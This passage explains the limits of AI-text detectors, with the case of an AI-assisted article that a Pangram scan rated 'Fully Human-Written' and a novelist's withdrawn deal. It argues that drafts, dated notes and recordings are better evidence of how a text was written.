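A detector can also rate an article as human-written when its author used a lot of AI. African Tech Roundup's *The badge says fully human* describes a piece that a Pangram scan on the newsletter platform Substack rated "Fully Human-Written", although its author had used AI tools to transcribe interviews, research and check facts, and sub-edit the text. The scan covered only the finished wording, so it could not show whether the AI-assisted research was right.

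A record of how a text developed is better evidence because it shows more than the finished text. Illingworth (2026), in *You Will Be Accused of Using AI*, recommends keeping one and describes the case of the novelist Jerry Falade. After readers of his manuscript suspected AI use, his agents withdrew it from a deal reportedly worth more than $2 million because they could no longer establish how it had been written. Falade denies using AI.

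Successive drafts can help a writer in this position, though someone could create a similar history by slowly retyping a chatbot's text. For journalism, dated notes and recordings are more useful, because an editor can compare them with the article. A recording of Joan Pell would let the editor hear whether she said "forty minutes".
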